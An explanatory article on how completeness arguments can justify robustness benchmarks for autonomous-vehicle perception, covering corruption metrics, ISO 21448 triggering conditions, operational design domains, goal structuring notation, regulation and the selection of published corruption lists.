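# Completeness arguments for robustness benchmarks of autonomous vehicle perception

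## Perception benchmarks, triggering conditions and residual risk

An autonomous vehicle's perception system turns sensor data into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. A robustness benchmark measures how well that system works on degraded data. Its developers take recordings made in good conditions, add controlled amounts of corruptions such as fog, darkness, blur or gaps in the data, and run the software again. A completeness argument gives reasons to believe that the benchmark's corruptions cover the conditions the vehicle will meet on the road.

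A benchmark covers a finite list of test conditions. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) built one for street scenes in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* and stated that nobody can foresee every condition or test every possible corruption. A manufacturer or assessor who wants to use the results as evidence of safety therefore has to explain why those conditions are enough for the vehicle being assessed. The explanation draws on machine-learning benchmarking and automotive safety engineering, whose terms do not match exactly.

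### What perception produces

Most automated vehicles carry cameras, radar and lidar. A camera records colour and texture but doesn't measure depth directly, and it depends heavily on light. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes to produce a point cloud, in which each point has three coordinates and an intensity. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of detectors, notes that lidar measures distance directly but that its points are sparse and colourless. Radar uses radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching, but its detail is much coarser.

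Software, usually including neural networks, combines these data into a list of objects with a category, position, size and speed for each. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, treat this list as the interface to the planning software, which decides when to steer and brake. They separate errors in the list into errors of state (a cyclist's listed speed is too low), classification (a pedestrian is listed as a cyclist) and existence. An existence error is either a false negative, where a real object is missing from the list, or a false positive, where the list includes an object that does not exist.

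The usual score for such a list is average precision (AP). A detector attaches a confidence to every object it reports. If the tester lowers the confidence threshold, the detector reports more of the real objects (recall rises) but also more objects that aren't there (precision falls). AP averages the precision over the range of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over object categories.

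### How a corruption benchmark works

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern that later driving benchmarks follow. It applies 15 algorithms that imitate noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each algorithm has five severities, giving 75 degraded versions of the same test. Researchers should not train their networks on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a network responds to corruptions it has not seen. Michaelis and colleagues then adapted the same 15 corruptions to object detection.

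A corruption is a function that takes clean data and returns worse data. Some are very simple. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) simulates a camera crash by dropping two, four or five of the vehicle's six cameras. Others are based on physics. To simulate lidar in fog, *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the intensity of each echo by e^(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α measures how strongly the fog absorbs and scatters light. The factor of 2 accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. With α at 0.01 per metre, an object 50 m away returns 37% of its clear-air intensity; if α doubles, it returns 14%. The simulation then compares this weakened echo with the strongest echo from the fog itself, and if the fog's echo is stronger, it replaces the real point with a false one.

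Adding simulated fog to a clean recording doesn't change the labels. The pedestrian is still in the same place, so a detector that no longer finds her has made an error, and nobody has to label a new image. This makes the method cheap, and Song and colleagues give cost as the reason so many groups simulate bad conditions instead of collecting data in them.

### Scores under corruption

The simplest summary is the average score over all corruption types and severities, which Michaelis and colleagues call mean performance under corruption (mPC). Dividing it by the clean score gives relative performance under corruption:

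rPC = mPC ÷ clean score

On their street scenes, Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, fell from an AP of 36.4 on clean images to an mPC of 12.2, so it kept about a third of its performance. Kong and colleagues call this ratio of mPC to clean AP the mean resilience rate, and Song and colleagues report one minus the ratio as the relative corruption error.

Hendrycks and Dietterich use a different idea, the corruption error (CE), which compares a model with a fixed baseline model. For corruption type c, with E for the error rate and a sum over the severities s:

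CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) for the tested model ÷ Σ E(c, s) for the baseline

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE over all corruption types. Lower is better, and the baseline scores 100% by construction. Dividing by the baseline's error keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average.

These measures can disagree about the same two models. Take two invented detectors, with accuracy on clean data, in fog and in darkness at three severities each:

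| | Clean | Fog (light, medium, heavy) | Darkness (light, medium, heavy) | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.60 | 0.54, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.57, 0.54, 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Baseline B | 0.50 | 0.46, 0.42, 0.35 | 0.48, 0.45, 0.42 | 0.43 |

Error is one minus accuracy. In fog, A's three errors add up to 1.71 and B's to 1.77, so A's CE is 0.97. In darkness, the sums are 1.41 and 1.65, so A's CE is 0.85. A's mCE is therefore 91%, which is better than the baseline. A is more accurate than B under corruption, but it also degrades more, keeping only 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 80% of its clean accuracy while B keeps 86%.

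Hendrycks and Dietterich knew about this and added a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. For detector A, the relative mCE is 164%. Real networks show the same pattern as this invented example. mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet, an older network, to 76.7% for the much more accurate ResNet-50, but Hendrycks and Dietterich saw negligible change in relative robustness across that generation of networks. Xie and colleagues tested 33 driving models and likewise found that scores under corruption rise with clean scores, but that relative robustness does not necessarily rise with them.

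"mCE" also has a second meaning. Song and colleagues describe a lidar benchmark in which it is the average drop from clean accuracy, with no baseline. By that definition A scores 12 points and B scores 7, which reverses their order. Dataset names are ambiguous too. "nuScenes-C" can mean a set with 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data, the eight camera corruptions of Xie and colleagues, or the eight lidar corruptions of Kong and colleagues. The 27-corruption version is still in use, for instance in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). Anyone who cites a score in a safety argument has to specify which formula and which dataset it came from.

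All these averages also give every corruption type the same weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur at roughly their real-world frequency, but their mCE leaves the frequencies out. This hardly matters for ranking image classifiers, but it does matter for a vehicle. Detector A averages 0.52 where darkness is nine times as common as fog, and 0.44 where fog is nine times as common as darkness.

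### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Safety engineers approach the problem by starting from accidents. They use the vocabulary of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). The standard deals with vehicles that cause danger even though nothing in them is broken.

A functional insufficiency is a limitation of a fault-free system that can contribute to dangerous behaviour. It may lie in the specification, for example if an uncommon road sign was left out, or in performance, for example if a sensor's range is too short. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency and starts a chain of events towards dangerous behaviour. Until that effect is proven, ISO calls it a potential triggering condition. The corruptions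 in a benchmark imitate potential triggering conditions. Low sun, to take a hypothetical example, would remain a potential triggering condition until it was shown to activate an insufficiency and start such a chain.

A car drives west along a city street at 50 km/h on a winter afternoon, and a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb. The triggering condition is the sun, which is just above the road and inside the camera's field of view. The camera has no fault, but it cannot capture the glare and the coat in one exposure, so the image around the pedestrian goes white. This limited dynamic range is the functional insufficiency. As a result, the camera's detections do not include the pedestrian, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. The lidar gets a few echoes from the coat, but this car's fusion software discards small clusters of points unless the camera confirms them. The pedestrian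 therefore enters the object list when the car is 15 m away instead of 40 m.

The planner brakes as soon as the entry appears. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 m to stop. It would have stopped with 19 m to spare from 40 m away, but from 15 m it reaches the pedestrian's path at about 32 km/h. The late braking is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the rest of the scenario, such as whether the pedestrian jumps back.

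A camera benchmark with a glare corruption would test only the middle of this chain, from degraded image to missing detection. The camera's weakness was dangerous here only in combination with the fusion rule (ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency). With a different rule, the lidar echoes might have been enough, and the camera's poor benchmark performance would then have had no consequence on the road. Conversely, a small loss of range can be dangerous if it affects braking, even if it barely changes the AP.

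### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous for the system and whether the developers know about them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the areas in their current naming:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

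The work consists of shrinking the two hazardous areas. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the edition that the 2022 standard replaced, gives the fullest account of how to do this. If no developer has thought about low sun, the scenario with the pedestrian is unknown and hazardous. If a test drive in low sun exposes it, it becomes known but is still hazardous. The developers can then fit a better camera, change the fusion rule or restrict when the car may drive itself. Once they have shown that the remedy works, the scenario is known and no longer hazardous.

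Known hazardous scenarios can be tested directly. For unknown ones, the 2019 edition relies on industry best practice, systematic analysis, design measures and dedicated experiments, and it sets the noticeably softer goal of making the area as small as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". A corruption benchmark consists of conditions that someone has already thought of, so its score is evidence about known scenarios. Any claim about unknown hazardous scenarios also needs a completeness argument.

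### Sensor faults are a separate matter

A failed camera would also have missed the pedestrian in the example. But that would be a sensor fault, and faults in electrical and electronic systems belong to functional safety, which is covered by a separate standard, ISO 26262. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, meaning faults built into the design. It treats the two separately because they need different countermeasures and because ISO 26262 assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended.

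The difference matters in practice because engineers can infer little about sun glare from evidence about camera failures, and vice versa. The rate of camera failures depends on the hardware, and engineers respond with failure-rate data, self-diagnosis and spare sensors. Glare can blind a camera that is working properly, so hardware self-diagnosis will correctly find no fault. Its frequency depends on latitude, season and the direction of the road. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category, and ISO's own overview lists the effects of weather and electromagnetic interference under both standards.

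Many benchmarks mix sensor failures with conditions that affect working sensors. Xie and colleagues score crashed cameras and lost frames, which they attribute to hardware problems, alongside fog, snow and darkness. Crashed cameras and lost frames are two of the eight corruptions, so they make up a quarter of any equally weighted average. Kong and colleagues have a category named "internal sensor failure", but most of it is not failure in ISO's sense. It includes the weak echo that a working lidar gets from a black car, interference from other vehicles' lidars, and a change to a different sensor model. This grouping is reasonable for researchers who want to know how models cope with bad data, but someone building a safety argument has to re-sort the corruptions by cause, because they are not labelled that way.

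### Residual risk

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures and tests. It is never zero, so developers need an acceptance criterion to compare it with, such as a maximum rate of accidents per kilometre derived from traffic statistics.

A high benchmark score does not imply a low residual risk. The score measures correct detections, averaged over a list of corruptions, usually with equal weights. Residual risk concerns injuries in every condition that occurs in the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate. It includes conditions missing from the benchmark's list, and weights each condition by how often it occurs and how severe the resulting injuries are. A detector could do well on all 27 corruptions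 of a benchmark and still fail in low sun if low sun is not among them. It could also lose many points on a kind of snow that never falls where the vehicle drives. Even for listed conditions, there is no settled way to infer injuries from detections. Hoss and colleagues reviewed the literature on how to test whether an uncertain perception system permits safe driving, and concluded that the question was still open.

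## Stating what the benchmark is supposed to cover

A developer who wants to use benchmark scores as evidence about residual risk needs a coverage claim that could turn out to be wrong, and an assessor needs to know beforehand what would show that it is wrong. The claim "the benchmark covers adverse weather" cannot be tested because it does not specify the vehicle, the roads or the amount of rain.

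### An illustrative vehicle

The examples and calculations from here on use an invented robotaxi, a taxi without a driver, which serves one city at up to 50 km/h. Its pedestrian detector combines data from a camera and a lidar. The service stops when it snows, so snow is outside the ODD. The developers have listed six factors that can degrade the detector's input and divided each into levels, with the normal state first:

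| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, light, moderate, heavy |
| Fog | none, light, moderate, dense |
| Sensor contamination | clean, light, moderate, heavy |
| Sun glare | none, moderate, strong |
| Ambient light | day, dusk, night |
| Lidar data loss | none, moderate, severe |

Sensor contamination is dirt or water on the sensors' covers. Lidar data loss means that points go missing while the lidar is working normally, for example because a wet, dark coat reflects too little of the laser pulse. A lidar that has stopped working is a sensor fault and needs a separate argument.

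Picking one level for every factor gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Of these, 384 pair sun glare with night and can't occur.

### Completeness and coverage

*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) distinguishes completeness from coverage, two terms that are easily confused. Completeness applies to a scenario concept, a scheme that sorts traffic into a finite set of categories. A scheme is sufficiently complete for a use case if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. It either does or doesn't, so completeness is binary. Coverage is the degree to which a set of scenarios or values represents a stated ODD or some other set fixed in advance.

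The robotaxi's table is complete if it has a row for every relevant kind of condition. Coverage measures how much of the table the tests use, and a coverage figure is nearly useless without its denominator. Suppose the benchmark degrades one factor at a time, which takes one clean test and 15 degraded ones. Those 16 tests include every level in the table, so they cover 100% of the levels, but they cover only 16 of the 1,728 combinations, or 0.9%.

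Neither figure shows whether the list is complete. If steam from street vents can hide a pedestrian and the list has no row for steam, the list is incomplete even at 100% coverage.

Coverage can also be measured against a set of recordings. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask separately whether a collection of scenarios covers the ODD and whether it covers the driving data behind it. A benchmark built from a city's summer recordings could cover everything in them and still contain none of the city's autumn fog.

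The yes-or-no definition still requires some judgement, because "sufficiently", "relevant" and "adequately" all need thresholds. Without them, two honest assessors can disagree about the same list. For the robotaxi, a condition might count as relevant if, alone or together with others, it can delay the detection of a pedestrian until the car no longer has room to stop. With the braking figures from the earlier low-sun example, the car needs about 21 m to stop from 50 km/h.

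### Goal structuring notation

Safety engineers often draw arguments of this kind in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A rectangle at the top holds the goal, a claim that can be true or false. Below it, a parallelogram holds the strategy, the reasoning for how several smaller goals together establish the larger one. The engineers keep splitting these subgoals until each has direct support from a piece of evidence, drawn as a circle. Boxes at the side hold the context, such as the ODD, and any assumptions.

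For the goal "the four rain levels cover the rain in the ODD", the strategy could be to argue over the range of intensities. One subgoal would be that the heaviest level is at least as heavy as any rain in which the service runs, with rain-gauge records as evidence. Another would be that the steps between levels are small enough that the detector does not fail between two levels it passes. Track tests at intermediate intensities could support that.

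Glasmacher and colleagues argue at every step that the goal holds because the subgoals hold and the strategy links them to the goal. This uniform wording makes a missing link easier to spot, but the argument can still be bad even if the diagram is tidy. In the rain example, both subgoals could be true and the goal false, because two showers of equal intensity can have drops of very different sizes, and the detector may work in only one of the showers.

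### Testing a step by trying to refute it

Glasmacher and colleagues write down a step's counter-hypothesis, a statement that would defeat the step if it were true, and look for evidence for it instead of trying to prove the step directly. If they find that the counter-hypothesis is true, either the strategy is inadequate or the scheme is incomplete. If the evidence refutes it, they count the strategy as confirmed. For the rain levels, a counter-hypothesis would be that the detector misses pedestrians in large-drop rain at an intensity it handled in fine rain. Tests on a track with two kinds of nozzle could show whether this is true.

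Knowledge of the system is enough to reject some counter-hypotheses. For example, radar can't detect colour, so a scheme for a function that uses only radar can leave out the colours of objects without being incomplete. Expert surveys are also a knowledge-based method. But argument can't reveal a scenario that nobody has thought of, so Glasmacher and colleagues also use recordings of real traffic. Among other things, they check whether new categories stop appearing as data accumulate.

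Glasmacher and colleagues tested one step of their argument, that their "base scenarios" are complete, against the counter-hypothesis that some moments in real traffic match none of them. A base scenario is an elementary arrangement of the automated vehicle and one other object, such as following a vehicle ahead. They wrote a detection rule for each base scenario and ran the rules on inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories of road users at four urban intersections. They found 59,253 base scenarios, with at least one in every second of the recordings.

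This result depends heavily on the requirement that rules be positive, meaning that they state what something is. If the categories were "vehicle" and "not a vehicle", everything would fall into one or the other, and no recording could expose a gap.

The robotaxi's developers could easily make this mistake by labeling as "clear" every recorded image without rain, fog, glare or dirt. An image full of steam would then count as clear, and the search for missing conditions would find none, however much they recorded. They also need to test for clear air directly, such as by requiring a minimum measured visibility, so that images of steam are grouped with those that fit no category.

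Even with good rules, finding no gaps is weak evidence of completeness if the search was narrow. Glasmacher and colleagues acknowledge that four intersections are far from complete for any reasonable ODD. A completeness claim also needs a date because, as they point out, new types of road user or new road layouts can make a complete scheme incomplete. They recommend regular comparison with current data.

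The method draws counter-hypotheses from the developers and also from the concerns of regulators, simulation engineers, customers and society at large, which it breaks down in the same way. This is useful because people are unlikely to notice what they left off their own list.

### Extending the argument to perception

The trial does not cover everything a perception benchmark needs. Glasmacher and colleagues assumed a generic system for which only the movements of other road users matter, and they left out perception phenomena. For such a system, a pedestrian crossing in fog is the same scenario as a pedestrian crossing in clear air. Their scheme includes weather, but they left the detailed argument about it to future work.

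Adding a list of weather types to their diagram wouldn't be enough, because which conditions matter depends on the sensors. For example, a camera may miss a grey coat against a grey wall, while a radar is unaffected by colour. The claim therefore has to specify the sensor set and the software version. It also has to address questions that don't arise for a catalogue of traffic movements, such as whether simulated fog affects a detector the same way as real fog, and whether a good detection score means the car will brake in time.

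For the robotaxi, the top claim could read: *In the stated ODD, the benchmark covers the conditions that degrade pedestrian detection by this camera, lidar and software version well enough for its results to support a limit on the remaining risk.*

To split the completeness argument into parts, suppose that the robotaxi passes the benchmark, enters service and hits a pedestrian because some condition degraded its perception. The condition may have been missing from the benchmark's list. If it was listed, the benchmark may have omitted the severity or combination of conditions that occurred. If the benchmark included those, the test data may have been unrealistic. If the data were realistic, the pass criterion was too lenient, because a detector with dangerous performance met it. These four failures account for every such accident, provided that nobody has changed the software or sensors since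 the test.

Because nobody can prove that a list of conditions is complete, the argument also needs a subclaim that the harm from any missing conditions would be limited.

| Subclaim | Statement for the robotaxi | Counter-hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Condition list | The six factors include every relevant kind of condition in the ODD for this sensor set. | A relevant condition occurs in the ODD and fits none of the six factors. |
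| Severities and combinations | The tests cover the levels and combinations that occur in the ODD. | The detector passes every tested combination but fails in an untested one that occurs in the ODD. |
| Test data | The corrupted data affect the detector as the real conditions do. | The detector finds pedestrians in simulated fog whom it would miss in real fog of the same density. |
| Pass criteria | A detector that passes lets the car react in time. | A detector that passes still reports a pedestrian too late for the car to stop. |
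| Unlisted conditions | The risk from conditions missing from the list stays below a stated limit. | Unlisted conditions cause harm more often than the limit allows. |

Some of these counter-hypotheses are much easier to test than others. One foggy morning could be enough for the developers to confirm the one about test data. For the one about unlisted conditions, they have nothing specific to look for, so they can only drive a lot and watch for problems.

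The developers claim that the list is complete, and they try to refute this claim. They also set a limit on what is missing from the list, because they could fail to find a gap that exists. They cannot rely on the limit alone, because they would then have to establish the safety of the whole system by driving, which would take billions of kilometres according to Glasmacher and colleagues. With the list, the limit does not have to cover the conditions that the developers have listed and tested properly.

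As in any GSN diagram, the top goal follows only if all the subgoals hold. An assessor who is 90% confident in each of the five subgoals, and considers them independent, should be only 59% confident that all five hold. Excellent evidence for one subgoal therefore does little to support the top goal if another subgoal has no evidence.

### Where the claim ends

All five subclaims refer to the ODD, so a vague ODD makes all of them vague. An ODD taxonomy is a tree of headings for describing an ODD. The taxonomy in ISO 34503, published in 2023, has three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include other traffic. Environmental conditions include weather, illumination and airborne particles such as fog and dust. A developer works down the tree and states which conditions the ODD includes and up to what value.

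The values in an ODD matter as much as its headings. ASAM, a vehicle-industry standards association, lists "measurable and verifiable" among the requirements for OpenODD, its machine-readable format for ODDs. A rainfall limit in millimetres per hour meets that requirement, unlike "up to heavy rain", because it can be checked against a rain gauge to determine whether the robotaxi was inside its ODD when something went wrong.

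A narrower ODD makes the list easier to complete. Excluding snow removed a row from the robotaxi's list. But snow can start in the middle of a trip, and the car then has to detect it and stop somewhere safe, using sensors that the snow is degrading. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a feature that also relies on perception to recognise its limits. The feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when its perception software judges the road and conditions suitable. If it wrongly judges them suitable, drivers let go where they still need to steer. An ODD limit therefore shortens the list only as far as the vehicle can recognise the limit, and the benchmark has to include conditions on both sides of it.

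ODD taxonomies mostly describe the vehicle's surroundings, including rain, fog, sun and darkness. Dirt on a lens and missing lidar points arise at the sensor, so developers who took their list only from such a taxonomy would probably have found four of the robotaxi's six factors. ISO 34502, a standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, does treat perception disturbances as a separate category.

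The six-layer model divides up a single driving scenario instead of a whole domain. In the version that Glasmacher and colleagues use, the layers are:

1. the road network, with its signs and signals
2. roadside structures
3. temporary changes to the road or the roadside, such as roadworks
4. moving objects
5. environmental conditions
6. digital information

The model helps a benchmark developer because one kind of degradation can have sources in several layers. Whether the sun shines into the camera, for example, depends on both the sun's position (layer 5) and the direction of the street (layer 1). A glass façade (layer 2) can reflect sunlight from an unexpected side, a steel plate over roadworks (layer 3) can reflect it from below, and at night the glare comes from oncoming headlights (layer 4). The robotaxi's table has a row for sun glare but none for headlights. Someone who goes through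 the layers one by one will notice this, and the developers then have to widen the row or explain why headlights don't matter.

Glasmacher and colleagues consider it the state of the art that the six layers can describe every element of a scenario, but this reflects expert agreement rather than proof. The "environmental conditions" layer is close to the catch-all category that their own rule forbids, since any new weather phenomenon will fit into it. The layers help people think of conditions to list, but the fact that every condition fits into a layer is no evidence that the list is complete.

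### What standards and regulators ask for

The standards give developers little guidance on how much coverage is enough. The current edition of ISO 21448 dates from 2022, and ISO registered a working draft of its successor in July 2026. Under the 2022 edition, the developer evaluates the residual risk and then judges whether the vehicle has achieved SOTIF before recommending its release. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the developer adopts an acceptance criterion, for instance that the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and uses it to derive targets for each class of scenario, including the required coverage and statistical confidence. Two manufacturers with different criteria can therefore arrive at different coverage targets under the same standard.

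Abbaspour and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, as a complement to ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 for safety-critical components that contain an AI model. The robotaxi's detector is such a component. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the product is safe enough, but leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. ISO 34505 covers test coverage most explicitly. Its scope includes methods for judging how well test cases cover the operational domain, along with the frequency and criticality of each scenario. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) adopts it unchanged as a British standard.

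Regulators have recently begun to ask for coverage explicitly. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation that would bind manufacturers remains a draft for the rest of 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries of the underlying agreement on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

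Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs, which require the manufacturer to explain how it chose scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and what methodology, metrics and targets it used. Assessors look at the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests. The evidence has to extend to foreseeable conditions at and beyond the edge of the ODD, which for the robotaxi would include the first minutes of snow. Foretellix concludes that miles driven are not evidence, but this goes further than the quoted paragraphs, which name real-world testing as one of three sources. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading.

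The quoted paragraphs give no numerical threshold for "reasonable". "Foreseeable" includes conditions the developers could have foreseen but didn't. Anyone who walks through the robotaxi's city in winter can see steam rising from the vents, so a manufacturer could hardly call steam unforeseeable just because its list omitted it.

UN working groups are still writing guidance on how to apply the text. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed wording on scenario selection, which is summarised in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these negotiations. The proposal encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and to justify the number, but it drops earlier references to statistical methods for deciding how many are enough. Another proposal in the site's records would let the approval authority name scenarios missing from the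 manufacturer's evidence and ask for further tests. The working group also lists an ODD taxonomy among the items that the first version of the rules does not address. Without a common taxonomy, two manufacturers can describe the same streets under different headings, and nobody can compare their coverage percentages.

The European Union has had binding rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, and they come closer to naming corruptions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "critical scenarios" to include environmental conditions, such as heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras. Component failures are classed separately as "failure scenarios", so the regulation distinguishes working sensors from broken ones much as the ISO standards do. An annex sets out principles for deriving scenarios from the ODD. *Commission Implementing Regulation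 (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the regulation, adding test scenarios for automated valet parking and requiring the manufacturer to run further ones from the ODD if the authority requests them. That requirement applies only to parking features, not to robotaxis on city streets.

The 2022 regulation also defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The robotaxi's developers can use this comparison to set the limit in their subclaim about unlisted conditions. Because the comparison covers overall risk, the limit can be no higher than the manually driven vehicle's risk minus the robotaxi's risk from listed conditions, sensor faults and all other sources.

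## How published corruption lists were chosen

Researchers have published lists of corruptions for driving since 2019, and the robotaxi's developers could save work by borrowing one. Whether a borrowed list supports the subclaim that every relevant condition is included depends on how the researchers chose its corruptions. They mostly picked ones that seemed common and varied, or took them from an earlier benchmark.

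### ImageNet-C

Several of the driving lists descend from ImageNet-C, a set of degraded photographs by Hendrycks and Dietterich. Its 15 corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted corruptions that are frequent in natural images, and they give a short reason for each. For example, Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and frosted-glass blur appears behind frosted windows. They do not report how often each corruption occurs or describe a procedure that would lead someone else to the same 15. They argue that the corruptions are diverse and numerous enough that a better score should indicate better robustness in general.

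When Michaelis and colleagues adapted the list to street scenes, they changed only the code, so that it would work on images of any size. They name fog, frost, snow, sandstorms and falling leaves as conditions an autonomous vehicle has to cope with, but the list includes only fog, frost and snow. It also leaves out rain. The closest corruption is "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on a lens and is one of four spare corruptions that researchers may use while still adjusting a model.

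### Lists made for vehicles

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) has the longest of the driving lists discussed here, with 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data. The paper applies them to three public driving datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The corruptions fall into five groups: 4 for weather, 10 for the sensors, 3 for motion, 8 for single objects (such as noise on the lidar points of one car) and 2 for misalignment between sensors. Dong and colleagues say that they designed the list with real-world driving in mind. Song and colleagues call the design systematic. The grouping is systematic, but it doesn't show that each group is complete. Darkness, for example, is missing from all five groups.

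Two shorter lists each cover one type of sensor. *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) lists eight camera corruptions: bright, dark, fog, snow, motion blur, colour quantisation (too few distinct colours), camera crash and lost frames. *Robo3D* (Kong and colleagues, 2023) lists eight lidar corruptions, grouped into severe weather, external disturbances and internal sensor failure.

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assembled ten corruptions for detectors that combine cameras and lidar, because RoboBEV covered only cameras and Robo3D only lidar. It took some simulation methods from earlier work and matched the fog in the images to the fog in the point cloud. It also states some severities in physical units, with fog at 300, 150 and 50 m visibility and snowfall at 5, 35 and 70 mm/h. The 27-corruption list gives severity only as levels 1 to 5, so developers whose ODD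 limits fog by visibility can't tell which of its levels they need.

The newest lists draw heavily on earlier ones. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models, networks that take in images and text and here write out the path the car should follow. Its benchmark, RoboDriveBench, has six sensor corruptions, for which it cites earlier benchmarks, and five corruptions of the text prompt, including missing words, passengers' chatter and malicious instructions. The prompt corruptions are new because the input is new, which shows that a list fits a particular system. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) adapts ImageNet-C's corruption models to a forward-facing car camera and lists 12 degradations, including glare and lens occlusion. The dataset is small, with ten clean clips of about four seconds each, recorded on two days in Michigan. It has no object labels, so the clips must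 be labelled before anyone can compute a detection score from them.

| Benchmark | Sensors | Corruption types | Severities | Basis of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (2019) | Camera | 15 | 5 | Authors' judgement |
| Cityscapes-C, the street scenes of Michaelis and colleagues (2019) | Camera | 15 | 5 | Earlier benchmark (ImageNet-C) |
| KITTI-C, nuScenes-C, Waymo-C (2023) | Camera, lidar | 27 | 5 | Authors' judgement |
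| Robo3D (2023) | Lidar | 8 | 3 | Authors' judgement |
| RoboBEV (2023) | Camera | 8 | 3 | Authors' judgement |
| MultiCorrupt (2024) | Camera, lidar | 10 | 3 | Authors' judgement and earlier benchmarks |
| RoboDriveBench (2025) | Camera, lidar | 6, plus 5 for text prompts | 3 for the sensor types | Earlier benchmarks for sensors, authors' judgement for prompts |
| DRIVE-C (2026) | Camera | 12 | 5 | Earlier benchmark (ImageNet-C), adapted |

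None of these lists rests on a stated procedure for deriving the conditions step by step from the vehicle and its surroundings. WildDash, a set of driving images that its makers chose with the help of a hazard analysis, is an exception to the general practice. Researchers who have criticised earlier lists have tended to focus on the number of corruptions. For example, *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) describes earlier lists of 7 and 15 corruptions as too limited for safety-critical uses such as driving, but counting corruptions can't establish how many would be enough.

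The lists fit the robotaxi poorly. All of them include snow, in which the service doesn't run. ImageNet-C, RoboBEV and MultiCorrupt omit rain. The robotaxi could meet sensor contamination on any wet day, but this appears only as lens occlusion in DRIVE-C and, if ice counts, as frost in the two oldest sets. All eight lists include fog, but they amount to much less than eight independent opinions because researchers read and copied one another's work. For the same reason, a condition that the early lists left out can easily stay out.

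### What the benchmarks found, and where scores stand

In 2023, Dong and colleagues found that motion corruptions reduced every model's performance the most, that detectors combining lidar and camera were more robust, and that camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable. On nuScenes-C, for example, the mAP of the camera-only detector BEVFormer falls from 41.7 on clean data to 5.7 in simulated snow.

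That number is out of date. RoboDistill, the detector presented in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* in September 2026, scores 70.5 on clean nuScenes data, 69.0 in snow and 68.0 in fog. Even its camera-only version drops only from 53.3 to 51.0 in snow. On KITTI-C, its largest variant beats its 2024 predecessor by only 0.2 to 0.4 points in each of the four weather corruptions, so simulated weather now hardly separates these two detectors. Scores still fall sharply under other corruptions, to 47.3 on nuScenes-C when the lidar loses part of its field of view, and from 88.1 to 53.2 on KITTI-C when objects move during the scan.

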